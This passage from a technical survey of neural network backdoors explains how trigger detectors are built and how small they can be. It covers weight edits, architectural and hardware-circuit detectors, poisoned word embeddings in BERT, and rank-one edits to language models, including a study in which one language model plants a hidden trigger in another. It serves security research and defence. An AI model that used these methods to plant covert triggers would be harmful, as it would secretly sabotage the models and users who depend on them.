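| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.55 | ResNet-18 | 0.83 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 0.07 | ResNet-18 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2.62 | ResNet-101 | 2.68 |

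Because the detectors almost never fire falsely, nearly all of this loss must come from the overwritten neurons. Cao and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls most on ImageNet because the task is more complex, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter. They appear to have tested one path per host. Another path could reduce accuracy much more, as some random paths did when Qi and colleagues overwrote them in a ResNet-101.

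Cao and colleagues also ran the handcrafted attack on the fully connected MNIST network, using 10,000 training images to guide it. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.20 points, compared with 0.98 for DFBA, and had a success rate of 94.59%. The difference in accuracy is only 22 test images, but it suggests that sample images do not guarantee a better choice of neurons, at least in a network with only 32 hidden neurons.

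### Sparse Backdoor: a signal in the last layers

DFBA's path runs from the pixels through every layer. Sparse Backdoor, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the host network. They tested it on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-Small).

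The untouched layers turn each picture into a list of features (4,096 numbers in the ConvNet, 512 in ResNet-18 and 384 in the transformer). The attacker chooses a direction s, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the features. They then search for a faint change to the pixels, of at most 24 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, that moves any picture's features in that direction. The trigger changes a clean picture's features x to roughly x + βs, where β is the strength of the signal.

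Each neuron in a fully connected layer has its own list of weights, w_j. The attacker changes this list, for a selected set of neurons, to

w_j + η_j + ξ_j s.

Here η_j is random noise (dither), and ξ_j is a single random number that sets how strongly the neuron responds to the direction s. A triggered picture changes the neuron's sum by about βξ_j, plus smaller contributions from the dither and the original weights. In a hidden layer, the neurons with the largest positive ξ_j respond most, and their joint response becomes the direction for the next layer. In the last layer, each neuron stands for a label, and the attacker gives the largest ξ_j to the label they want. Only the ConvNet has a hidden fully connected layer. ResNet-18 and the transformer have a single fully connected layer, so the signal goes straight from the features to the labels.

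The name "Sparse" is misleading about how many weights change, because the dither alters every weight of each selected neuron. With ten labels, the attack changes all 5,120 weights (10 × 512) in the last layer of ResNet-18 and all 3,840 (10 × 384) in the transformer's. In the ConvNet, it changes all 4,096 weights of each of 39 hidden neurons (159,744 in total) and the weights of five labels.

The dither is meant to hide the backdoor and plays no part in switching it on. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if a well-known statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoor from dither alone in very wide layers. However, the signal in their experiments was hundreds of times stronger than the scale in the proof's condition.

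The dither does little damage to clean outputs because it usually shifts the host's scores too little to change which one is highest. An image keeps its label if its highest score leads the second highest by at least twice the largest shift in any score. This condition held for 97% to 99.7% of test images in ResNet-18 and the transformer, but only 77% to 88% in the ConvNet. Images can also keep their labels without meeting it, and the ConvNet's label stayed the same on at least 97% of images.

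| Image set | Host | Clean accuracy before | Drop with dither alone | Drop with full backdoor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 0.2 | 6.1 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 0.0 | 8.5 | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 0.2 | 5.9 | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 0.0 | 9.1 | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 95.5% |
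| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 0.2 | 7.9 | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 0.0 | 7.0 | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 70.8% |

These are averages over ten runs. The abstract gives the loss as 1.5 to 8 points, but the averages range from 0.2 to 9.1. The attack's success rate on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. The same trigger made the unmodified ConvNet output the attacker's label for 28.6% of SVHN images, so some of the success is not due to the backdoor.

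On CIFAR-10, the dither lowered the ConvNet's accuracy by 0.24 points but changed 2.8% of its predicted labels. More than nine tenths of these changes do not show up in the accuracy figure, because they either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another.

Nearly all the damage comes from the term ξ_j s, which the margin condition does not cover. On a clean picture, this term changes the score of label j by ξ_j times the component of the picture's features in the direction s. In ResNet-18 and the transformer, Sparse Backdoor has no threshold, so it shifts the scores of every picture whose features are not exactly orthogonal to s. DFBA's switch, by contrast, outputs exactly zero below its threshold.

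The features were more closely aligned with s in ResNet-18, where the average cosine was 0.27 to 0.31, than in the transformer, where it was 0.11 to 0.18 (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). Given the published ratios between signal and dither, the signal moves a clean picture's scores roughly 25 to 50 times as far as the dither does in ResNet-18, and 9 to 20 times as far in the transformer. The transformer's highest score also leads the next by more, about 11 points on average compared with about 7 in ResNet-18. The smaller shifts and larger margins together probably explain why the transformer lost so little accuracy.

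### Changed weights and lost accuracy

The number of changed parameters sets no upper or lower limit on how much accuracy a classifier loses. Adding 1,000 to the bias of one label makes the network give that label to practically every picture, and its accuracy on a balanced ten-class test falls to 10%. But changing a thousand weights that lead out of a neuron whose output is always zero has no effect.

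The hand-set attacks show the same thing to a lesser degree. Cao and colleagues used a fully connected network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. DFBA changes 779 parameters in this network. It sets 768 of one hidden neuron's incoming weights to zero, replaces that neuron's bias and changes its ten outgoing weights. In their small convolutional network, DFBA changes about 3,622 parameters, most of them in a single neuron that has 3,200 inputs.

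| Change | Host | Image set | Changed parameters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | Fully connected | MNIST | 779 | 0.98 |
| DFBA | Convolutional | MNIST | 3,622 | 0.02 |
| DFBA | Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 779 | 0.29 |
| DFBA | Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 3,622 | 0.54 |
| Dither alone | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 5,120 | 0.0 |
| Sparse Backdoor | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 5,120 | 9.1 |

On MNIST, the larger edit reduced the number of correctly classified test images by two, and the smaller edit reduced it by 98. On Fashion-MNIST, the larger edit lowered accuracy more, although the networks have the same layers and DFBA changes the same number of parameters. With only one path per host, these differences may be due largely to which neuron the attacker happened to pick. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the same 5,120 weights change in both. Changing them randomly has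 no measurable effect on accuracy, while adding a signal in one direction lowers it by 9 points.

An edit's effect on clean accuracy depends on how far it moves the scores of clean pictures, compared with the host's margins. If an attacker changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output before the non-linear function changes by ΔW·a, where a is the vector of inputs the layer receives for a given picture. Small random weight changes largely cancel in this sum, but changes aligned with the usual inputs add up. Later layers may then remove the difference or amplify it. Deleting a neuron is harmful when later layers depend on its output, even if it has few weights.

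The test that Hong and colleagues use to choose neurons measures this effect directly but coarsely. An attacker without images cannot run it, and Cao and colleagues leave better ways of selecting neurons without data to future work. Such a test would predict almost all of DFBA's loss in clean accuracy, because the backdoored network behaves on clean images exactly like the host with the path deleted.

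## Detectors with no trained parameters: network structure and chip circuits

All the detectors described so far rely on weights, which retraining can change or erase. A detector can also consist of fixed calculations in the network's design or circuits on the chip that runs it, and may then have no trainable parameters.

### A detector made from pooling and exponentials

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a second route to an image classifier. The normal route takes the image through the convolutional layers, a pooling layer that shrinks each map to a small grid, and then the fully connected layers. The second route runs from the image straight to the pooling layer and contains only the trigger detector, whose output the network adds to the pooled features. An output of zero leaves the classifier unchanged, but a large one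 overwhelms the features and corrupts the classifier's answer.

The trigger is a 3 × 3 checkerboard of black and white pixels in the bottom left corner. For every 3 × 3 region of the image, the detector computes

A = mean[(e^(βx) − δ)^α] × mean[(e^(−βx) − δ)^α].

Here x is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and each mean is over the nine pixels. The first mean is large only if the region contains white pixels, and the second only if it contains black ones. The constants β, δ and α are part of the network's code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues give β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10 for a simpler first version, and this section uses the same values to illustrate the current version.

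In the first mean, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)¹⁰ ≈ 224.4, a black one (1/e − 1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, and a mid-grey one nothing. In the second mean, black and white swap roles. For a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, this gives

first mean = (5 × 224.4 + 4 × 0.01)/9 ≈ 124.6
second mean = (4 × 224.4 + 5 × 0.01)/9 ≈ 99.7
A ≈ 12,430.

Other patches give very different results.

| Patch of 3 × 3 pixels | Detector's output A |
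|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 5 white and 4 black | 12,430 |
| Straight edge, 6 white and 3 black | 11,187 |
| 1 white, 1 black, 7 mid-grey | 621 |
| Checkerboard of near-white (0.9) and near-black (−0.9) | 476 |
| All white or all black | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard of light grey (0.5) and dark grey (−0.5) | 0.00004 |

The tenth power makes the detector ignore everything except almost pure black and white, and the multiplication means that both must be present. But a mean does not depend on where the pixels are. Any arrangement of five white and four black pixels gives 12,430, and a plain black-and-white edge gives 90% of that. With these constants, the formula detects extreme contrast in a small area and not a checkerboard as such. Bober-Irizar and colleagues are right that a white region cannot set it off, but black lettering on a white sign might. (Their printed formula could also mean taking the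 power after the mean. In that case the checkerboard would score about 0.000003 and an all-white patch 2.3, so the power has to come first.)

### Why retraining does not remove it

Retraining from scratch replaces every weight but leaves this detector intact, because it has no weights and its operations are part of the network's code. The attack can still fail if the detector often fires on clean training images, because the other layers can then learn a copy of its signal and subtract it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found this with some designs.

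If the detector outputs exactly zero for every training image, the network cannot learn to compensate for it, because its outputs and weight updates are the same as they would be without a detector. A low false firing rate therefore protects the backdoor as well as the clean accuracy. Networks with the first version of the detector, which responded to any 3 × 3 block of white pixels, had lower clean accuracy than networks with the checkerboard version.

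The detector also has to read the image directly. Retraining changes what each convolutional filter does, even on the same data, so a fixed calculation later in the network would receive different inputs after each retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find a backdoored network structure by automatic search. The trigger lowered accuracy only slightly, and further training removed the effect within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

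The detector can still fail if the user prepares the images differently. If black is 0, another common convention, instead of −1, a black pixel contributes nothing to the second mean. With the constants above, the checkerboard's score then falls from 12,430 to 0.7, below that of a plain white patch.

### Clean accuracy and the choice of label

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with BadNets and with Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack. For each attack, they trained 50 copies of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Among the copies with at least 75% clean accuracy, they reported the one whose accuracy the trigger reduced by the largest factor.

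| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The architectural backdoor's clean accuracy is 1.2 points below that of the network without a backdoor. Each row reports one copy selected from 50, and training noise and the selection could explain a difference of this size, so the table does not show how much the detector itself lowers accuracy.

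The attacks differ much more after further training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs and then on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch on the Belgian signs and the BadNets one faded slowly, but the architectural one remained. In a harder test, they reset all the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained the networks to recognise twelve celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the BadNets and handcrafted networks than on a clean one, but it reduced the architectural network's accuracy to chance. Bober-Irizar and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy in this test modest, but they only plot it and give no figure.

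In its standard form, the trigger lowers the network's accuracy but doesn't let the attacker choose the label. The network tends to give all triggered images the same label, so its accuracy on ten classes is almost exactly 10%. In the celebrity test, it labelled them all as Will Smith. The label depends on the weights that the user's training produces, and it sometimes changed during training on Belgian signs.

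An attacker who wants to choose the label has to connect the detector to that label's output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did this in a VGG-11 and report that, after retraining from scratch, every triggered image received the chosen label, whichever class they picked. They preferred the untargeted version because an output layer that treats one class differently is easy to notice.

### Later designs

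Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, survey the work that followed. They report that a backdoor from Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, still succeeded 96.2% of the time after a complete retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for BadNets. They do not specify whether success means producing a chosen label or any wrong answer. The survey's second-hand figures also need some caution. For example, it states that subnet replacement lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than 2%, but a loss that small is typical only of VGG-16.

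ImpNet, a newer design, adds the detector while a compiler turns the finished network into machine code, so neither the weights nor the source code contain it. According to Childress and colleagues, the detector responds only to very specific binary patterns and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Another newer design has a payload that lets one user's input copy or overwrite the results of other users whose inputs are in the same batch.

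A fixed detector can also respond to a trigger that people cannot see. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel value by at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Their detector divides each value by 255, multiplies it by 10,000, rounds it and counts how many results are even. About half should be even in an ordinary photograph, but nearly all are in a triggered one, and the detector's output grows exponentially once the count passes a threshold. One step is always enough to make an odd result even, because a step changes the result by 39 or 40, and at least one of the two possible steps, up or down, changes it by 39.

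This trigger also only degrades the network's answers, but it makes nearly all of them wrong. Ma and colleagues added it to the test images of one CIFAR-10 class, then two, and so on up to five. Accuracy fell from 81% to 73%, 64%, 56%, 49% and 41%. If the network got every triggered image wrong and was equally accurate on all classes, each triggered class would lower accuracy by 8.1 points, giving almost the same figures: 73%, 65%, 57%, 49% and 41%. Ma and colleagues do not report the host's accuracy without the detector, so the detector's effect on clean images is unknown. Pure black and pure white both count as even, so a clean image that is mostly black and white, such as a scanned page, would also activate the detector.

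### HAMLOCK: a neuron and a circuit

A chip circuit can do part of the trigger detection. *HAMLOCK*, by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida, describes one such method, which gained wider attention in June 2026 through Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. The researchers changed a few neurons to respond strongly to the trigger and designed a small circuit that monitors those neurons and changes the output. The payload exists only on the chip. Without the circuit, the network gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images.

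The researchers first found that a circuit could not simply monitor a network with an ordinary poisoned-data backdoor, because no single neuron's output clearly separated clean images from triggered ones. They therefore had to create one that did.

In the one-neuron version, the detector is a first-layer neuron with no weights outside the trigger's 3 × 3 area. The attacker either designs the trigger to fit the remaining weights, as in DFBA, or picks a trigger and flips the signs of the weights to fit it. They then set the bias so that the neuron's sum is positive for the trigger and negative for clean images. The chip stores each number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, so the circuit only has to read the sign bit. It presumably reads this bit before the ReLU, since the ReLU's output is never negative.

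The three-neuron version uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. The researchers choose and adjust these neurons much as Hong and colleagues did. They accept a neuron only if switching it off lowers accuracy on 100 images by at most 0.05%. With so few images, this means no loss in accuracy.

The circuit then compares the exponent of each neuron's output with a threshold and fires only if all three exceed it. The exponent gives a number's size only to within a factor of two, so 4.1 and 7.9 have the same exponent, but 8.1 has a larger one. Requiring all three neurons to pass makes up for this coarseness. If each neuron passed on 10% of clean images, independently of the others, all three would pass on only 0.1%.

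When the circuit fires, a second circuit raises the attacker's label's score by adding a constant to the score's exponent. Taken literally, this multiplies the score by a power of two, which would make a negative score more negative. The one-neuron version succeeded on every triggered image, so the experiments may have added the constant to the score itself.

| Image set | Host | Clean accuracy before | Drop, one neuron (trigger fitted) | Drop, one neuron (weights fitted) | Drop, three neurons | Success rate, three neurons |
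|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.9% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 94.7% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.9% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 97.0% |

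The drops are in percentage points. For MNIST and GTSRB, the three-neuron tests started from slightly more accurate hosts. The paper's text gives maximum drops of 0.3 points for MNIST and 2.6 for ImageNet, but its table shows 0.4 and 2.8.

In every row, clean accuracy is the same with and without the malicious chip, so false firing had no measurable effect and the whole loss comes from the changed neurons. Clean accuracy falls as more neurons are changed. In the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, changing one neuron in a randomly chosen layer gave a success rate of 74% and clean accuracy of 92.3%, while changing nine neurons in nine layers gave 97.7% and 89.3%.

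HAMLOCK also survived fine-tuning. The one-neuron version still had a success rate of 100%, and the three-neuron version between 90% and 100%. The researchers suggest that this is because the network itself labels triggered images correctly, so fine-tuning has no error to correct. If the network were retrained from scratch, its new random weights would almost certainly not respond to the trigger, so the circuit would have no signal to detect.

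### Area, power and gates

The researchers designed the circuits for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and calculated their area and power consumption. The one-neuron circuit takes up 71.3 square micrometres and uses 0.008 milliwatts, and the three-neuron circuit takes up 99.96 square micrometres and uses 0.0237 milliwatts.

| Chip for | Chip area (µm²) | Added area, one / three neurons | Chip power (mW) | Added power, one / three neurons |
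|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.1% | 0.70 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | 0.003% / 0.004% | 186.70 | 0.004% / 0.01% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.60 | 0.02% / 0.05% |

The percentages depend heavily on the host chip. VGG-16 is a far larger network than LeNet, but its chip is smaller here because the design reuses the same circuits for many calculations. The paper's abstract mentions overheads "as low as 0.01%" but not the 3.39% increase in power on the VGG-16 chip.

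A simple two-input logic gate occupies about 2 square micrometres in this process, so the two circuits are roughly the size of 35 and 50 gates. Reading one sign bit needs almost no gates, so most of the smaller circuit is probably the payload. If the payload is the same in both versions, the three comparisons account for the difference of about 29 square micrometres, or around 15 gates.

Circuits can also combine detectors. The researchers used two patches in different corners and built one circuit that fired only when both patches were present and another that fired when either was. Both circuits worked every time. The researchers also describe circuits that fire after several triggers in a fixed order or after a certain number of inputs, but report no tests of these. All the experiments used image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects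 the detection method to work for language models too, which his group is now studying.

### What a parameter count leaves out

A detector can have a parameter count of zero simply because of how its calculation is written. Taking the mean of nine pixels is the same operation as applying a convolutional filter whose nine weights are all 1/9, but software counts no parameters for the mean and nine for the filter. Similarly, an attacker could write the 361 weights and biases of a single-label TrojanNet into the code as constants, which would reduce the parameter count to zero without making the detector any smaller.

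A detector with no trained parameters can still need many operations. For one 3 × 3 patch in one colour, the checkerboard detector needs 18 exponentials and about 110 simpler operations. It examines every position in all three colours, which takes about 95,000 operations for a CIFAR-10 image. The single-label TrojanNet has 361 parameters but needs only about 700 operations, because it reads one fixed patch.

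HAMLOCK's circuit looks tiny for a different reason. The host network performs most of the detection, because one of its neurons reduces the image patch to a single number before the circuit reads it. The circuit therefore stays the same size when the trigger gets larger. An earlier design for a malicious chip compared 72 bits of an image patch directly, and a circuit of that type grows with the trigger. In VGG-16, HAMLOCK's neuron has 27 weights and a bias, so the detector consists of 28 parameters and a connection to one sign bit. In the three-neuron version, a single neuron in one of VGG-16's widest layers has 4,609 parameters.

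The number of overwritten parameters can be even smaller. VGG-16's first filters are the same size as the trigger, so an attacker who fits the trigger to the filter has no weights to remove and apparently only has to change the bias. On ImageNet, this version lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

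## Triggers in text: changing one word's vector

An image detector has to find a pattern in pixel values, which can match it approximately. Text reaches a language model already split into numbered tokens, so the host model can recognise one rare word without an added detector. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used this in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* to put a backdoor into text classifiers by changing one word's stored vector.

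A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and finds each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model then uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a row of values in a large table. All later layers work on these rows and never receive the letters.

Yang and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT-base, whose word-embedding table has 30,522 rows of 768 values each. They replaced one row, about 0.0007% of the model's roughly 110 million parameters.

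### Finding the new vector

The trigger is a string that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, such as "cf", "mn" or "tq". The attacker looks for the row e that maximises

E[1{f(x ⊕ t; e) = y_T}].

Here x is a text that does not belong to the attacker's label y_T, x ⊕ t is the same text with the trigger t inserted, and f(·; e) is the label the classifier gives when the trigger's row is e. The bracket is 1 when the classifier gives y_T and 0 otherwise, so its average E is the attack success rate. In practice, training minimises an ordinary classification loss instead, because a tiny change to e usually changes no label, so the success rate doesn't show which way to adjust e. After each step, Yang and colleagues rescale the row to its original length, so only its direction changes.

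The usual objective for a backdoor has a second term, which penalises changes to the classifier's behaviour on clean text. Yang and colleagues drop this term because it is zero whenever the clean text does not contain the trigger. Without it, the attacker doesn't need examples of the classifier's task, and Wikipedia passages with the trigger inserted are enough.

### Why other text is unaffected

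The table lookup is equivalent to the multiplication o·E, where E is now the embedding table and o is a list of 30,522 numbers with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. If the text does not contain the trigger, every o has a 0 at the position of the changed row. The later layers then receive the same numbers as before the change, so the model gives the same label with the same confidence. Accuracy can change only on clean texts that contain the trigger token.

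Yang and colleagues compared their attack with BadNet, which here means training all the model's weights on poisoned text.

| Test set | Clean accuracy before | After changing one row | Success rate, task data / Wikipedia | Clean accuracy after BadNet, task data / Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, one sentence) | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% / 100% | 91.51% / 62.39% |
| IMDb (film reviews, full length) | 93.58% | 93.57% | 99.24% / 98.61% | 88.56% / 50.08% |
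| Amazon (product reviews) | 97.03% | 97.00% | 100% / 99.94% | 96.42% / 89.25% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.56% | 91.56% | 100% / 100% | 90.08% / 52.70% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 91.41% | 91.38% | 100% / 100% | 89.96% / 43.23% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 54.59% | 54.59% | nearly 100% / nearly 100% | 53.57% / 51.45% |

With task data, both methods poisoned the same texts, so BadNet's larger losses must come from changing the rest of the model. With Wikipedia passages, BadNet overwrote much of what the classifier had learned, while the one-row attack did as little damage as before.

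The drops of 0.01 and 0.03 points probably come from test texts that contain the trigger, in which case they are not exceptions to the rule. For Amazon, the earlier formula for the drop, q(a − s), gives a rough estimate of how many texts do. If the host correctly labels 97% of the reviews that contain the trigger, and half of them belong to the attacker's class, a drop of 0.03 points means that about 0.06% of all the reviews contain it, or about 250 out of 400,000. That is plausible for product reviews, where "mb" can mean megabytes and "cf" a type of memory card.

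An attacker also has to check whether the tokenizer splits the trigger word. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "embeddings", for example, so its tokenizer splits the word into "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". Changing the vector for one of these pieces would affect every text in which the tokenizer produces that piece.

### Detection without a detector

In this attack, the tokenizer identifies the trigger exactly, and the table lookup passes on the changed row only when the trigger is present. Together they act as the detector. The host already needs both to process ordinary text, so the detector adds no parameters, and all 768 changed values belong to the payload. The detector also needs no threshold, because a token's number either matches the trigger's or doesn't. DFBA's switch for images needed one because a patch can be close to the trigger without matching it.

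The lookup never misses the trigger, so an attack can fail only in the payload, when the rest of the text outweighs the changed row. Yang and colleagues' results on long texts fit this explanation. A vector they trained on SST-2, whose training sentences average 10 words, worked on only 73.1% of Amazon reviews, which average 78 words. A vector they trained on 300-word Wikipedia passages worked on 99.9% of them. They also inserted one trigger per 100 words, so a typical IMDb review of 229 words contained more than one copy.

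On SST-5, changing five rows, or 3,840 values, gave each of the five labels its own trigger word. Each extra label requires 768 values, compared with nine in TrojanNet, because each row must produce its target label by itself. The backdoor still worked on more than 98% of triggered texts after further training on clean reviews, probably in part because the trigger words seldom appear in those reviews, so the training hardly changes their rows.

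### Phrases, styles and topics

Changing one word's vector is not enough to make a phrase the trigger, because the model uses the same vector whether or not the other words are present. Some other part of the model has to detect the combination, and it may do so badly.

In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used poisoned data to train a BERT classifier for IMDb reviews to respond to a 14-word sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend.

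| Inserted text | Share of reviews given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| The full sentence | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% |

The clean classifier gave that label to only 6% to 7% of the same reviews. Clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points, from 93.46% to 93.41%. The detector fired on sentences that real reviewers might well write, but few of the test reviews can have contained them.

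Yang and colleagues measure this problem by averaging the success rates of several fragments of the trigger, and they call the result the false triggered rate. This differs from the false firing rate defined earlier, which also depends on how often the fragments occur. A fragment that works 94% of the time but appears in one review in 10,000 adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the false firing rate.

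One proposed attack changes the embedding rows of several trigger words so that the backdoor works only when all the words appear. Its training data includes texts that are missing one of the words and keep their correct labels. For n words in BERT-base, the attack changes 768n values. The lookup still detects each word without extra computation, but the host's later layers must detect whether all of them are present. The guarantee for clean text is also weaker, because the model uses a changed row for any review that contains even one of the words.

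Some triggers have no fixed words. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists an ethnicity, a profession and a writing style among the triggers researchers have used. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes (2025) edited language models to respond to topics such as "computer science" and "ancient civilizations". A text can be about computer science without containing that phrase, so the detector has to use features the host computes from many words. Image filters are hard to detect for a similar reason.

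### Small edits inside language models

Researchers can write a detector for such triggers into the layers after the embedding table. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early example, adapts a method for correcting facts in language models. The method treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps input vectors to output vectors, and changes the matrix so that the trigger's input vector returns the attacker's output. Inside the model, the trigger's vector varies with the surrounding text, so Li and colleagues calculated one for each of 15 example texts. They report success rates near 100% with small side effects. When they instead trained the whole of GPT2-XL on poisoned film reviews, its score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 25% to 29%.

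Model owners can use similar edits to add fingerprints, which are secret prompts with unusual answers that help them prove a copied model is theirs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, wrote ten of these into LLaMA2-7B and found only small changes in average performance on 20 benchmarks. The five matrices they edited hold about 225 million weights, or 3% of the model, though they call the edit sparse. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) compares several ways to add fingerprints and reports that the editing-based ones lowered accuracy, averaged over three models, by at most 0.18 points.

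Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, report the size of the edits and their effect on ordinary benchmarks. They had one language model edit the weights of three smaller ones that classified film or business reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a single § directly after "Sentiment:" at the end of the prompt. The edited model had to label positive reviews as negative when the trigger was present, and ignore near misses such as "§ §" or a § inside the review. Changing the vector for § would not have worked, because the model uses the same vector in near misses.

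In 17 of the 18 runs, the final edit was in the model's last block of layers, where each position already carries information about the surrounding text. In one run, the exact trigger differed from near misses by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the first layer and 60 in the last.

The smallest edit rewrote one neuron in Llama-3.2-1B. For an input vector x, this kind of neuron computes

z = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

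and adds z·d to the model's running result, where SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e^(−a)). Each of the vectors g, u and d has 2,048 values, which makes 6,144 in total, or 0.0005% of the model. The detector consists of g and u, with 4,096 values, and d is the payload. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs but, unlike ReLU, not exactly zero, so the neuron is never completely silent.

The edit flipped 99.8% of positive IMDb reviews and all positive Yelp reviews. Errors on near misses rose by at most 0.05 points. Accuracy on clean reviews and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, did not change. These results come from only one run, and the editing model did not find such a small solution in any other run.

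The other 17 runs changed a whole matrix W to W + αuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors and α is a number. For an input a, this adds αu(v·a) to the layer's output. The product v·a acts as the detector and u as the payload. In one run on SmolLM3-3B, the edit changed 22.47 million weights, but two vectors with a total of 13,056 values determine all these changes. The number of changed weights therefore greatly overstates the detector's size, and Wang and colleagues found that this number did not consistently predict how well a trigger worked.

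Like Sparse Backdoor's, this kind of detector has no threshold, which may be why near misses caused more errors here. The worst increase in errors on near misses, averaged over all 18 runs, was 3.7 points on the type of review used for editing and 6.5 points on the other type.

The average changes on ordinary benchmarks, over six runs per model, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | SmolLM3-3B |
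|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice tests, points | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| IFEval (following instructions), points | −0.80 | +0.03 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K, correct number, points | −2.54 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| GSM8K, correct number in the required format, points | −2.57 | −0.10 | −2.41 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | +0.16% | +0.70% | +0.43% |

In the abstract, general capabilities stay within 1.7 points of the original models. This is an average over all three models, and Qwen lost about 2.5 points in mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the one run that edited a middle block, which lost 6.25 points. Without that run, Qwen's average loss is still about 1.8 points. SmolLM3's loss comes mostly from formatting, since 80% of the answers it lost still had the right number.

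As with Sparse Backdoor's dither, a small net change can hide larger ones that offset each other. On clean reviews of the type not used for editing, Llama's accuracy fell by an average of only 0.09 points, but about 46 of roughly 4,090 labels changed. The error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones.

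## How small a trigger detector can be

The detectors described so far have between zero and about 9,000 working parameters. The table lists the main ones whose size can be worked out from a published design. The fifth column shows what the host or the input format contributes to detection that the parameter count leaves out. Drops are in percentage points.

| Design and host | Trigger | Working parameters | Overwritten parameters | Supplied free | Clean accuracy drop |
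|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet, one label (traffic signs) | 4 × 4 patch | 361 | 0 | Fixed position | 0.0 |
| TrojanNet, 1,000 labels (ImageNet) | 1,000 such patches | 9,352 | 0 | Fixed position | 0.1 |
| Subnet replacement, VGG-16 (ImageNet) | Patch | 200 | 305,716 | Nothing | 1.28 (median) |
| Subnet replacement, VGG-16 (ImageNet) | Physical object | 613 | about 577,000 | Nothing | 6.19 |
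| Subnet replacement, VGG-16 (ImageNet) | Photo filter | 1,242 | about 848,000 | Nothing | 3.15 to 10.35 |
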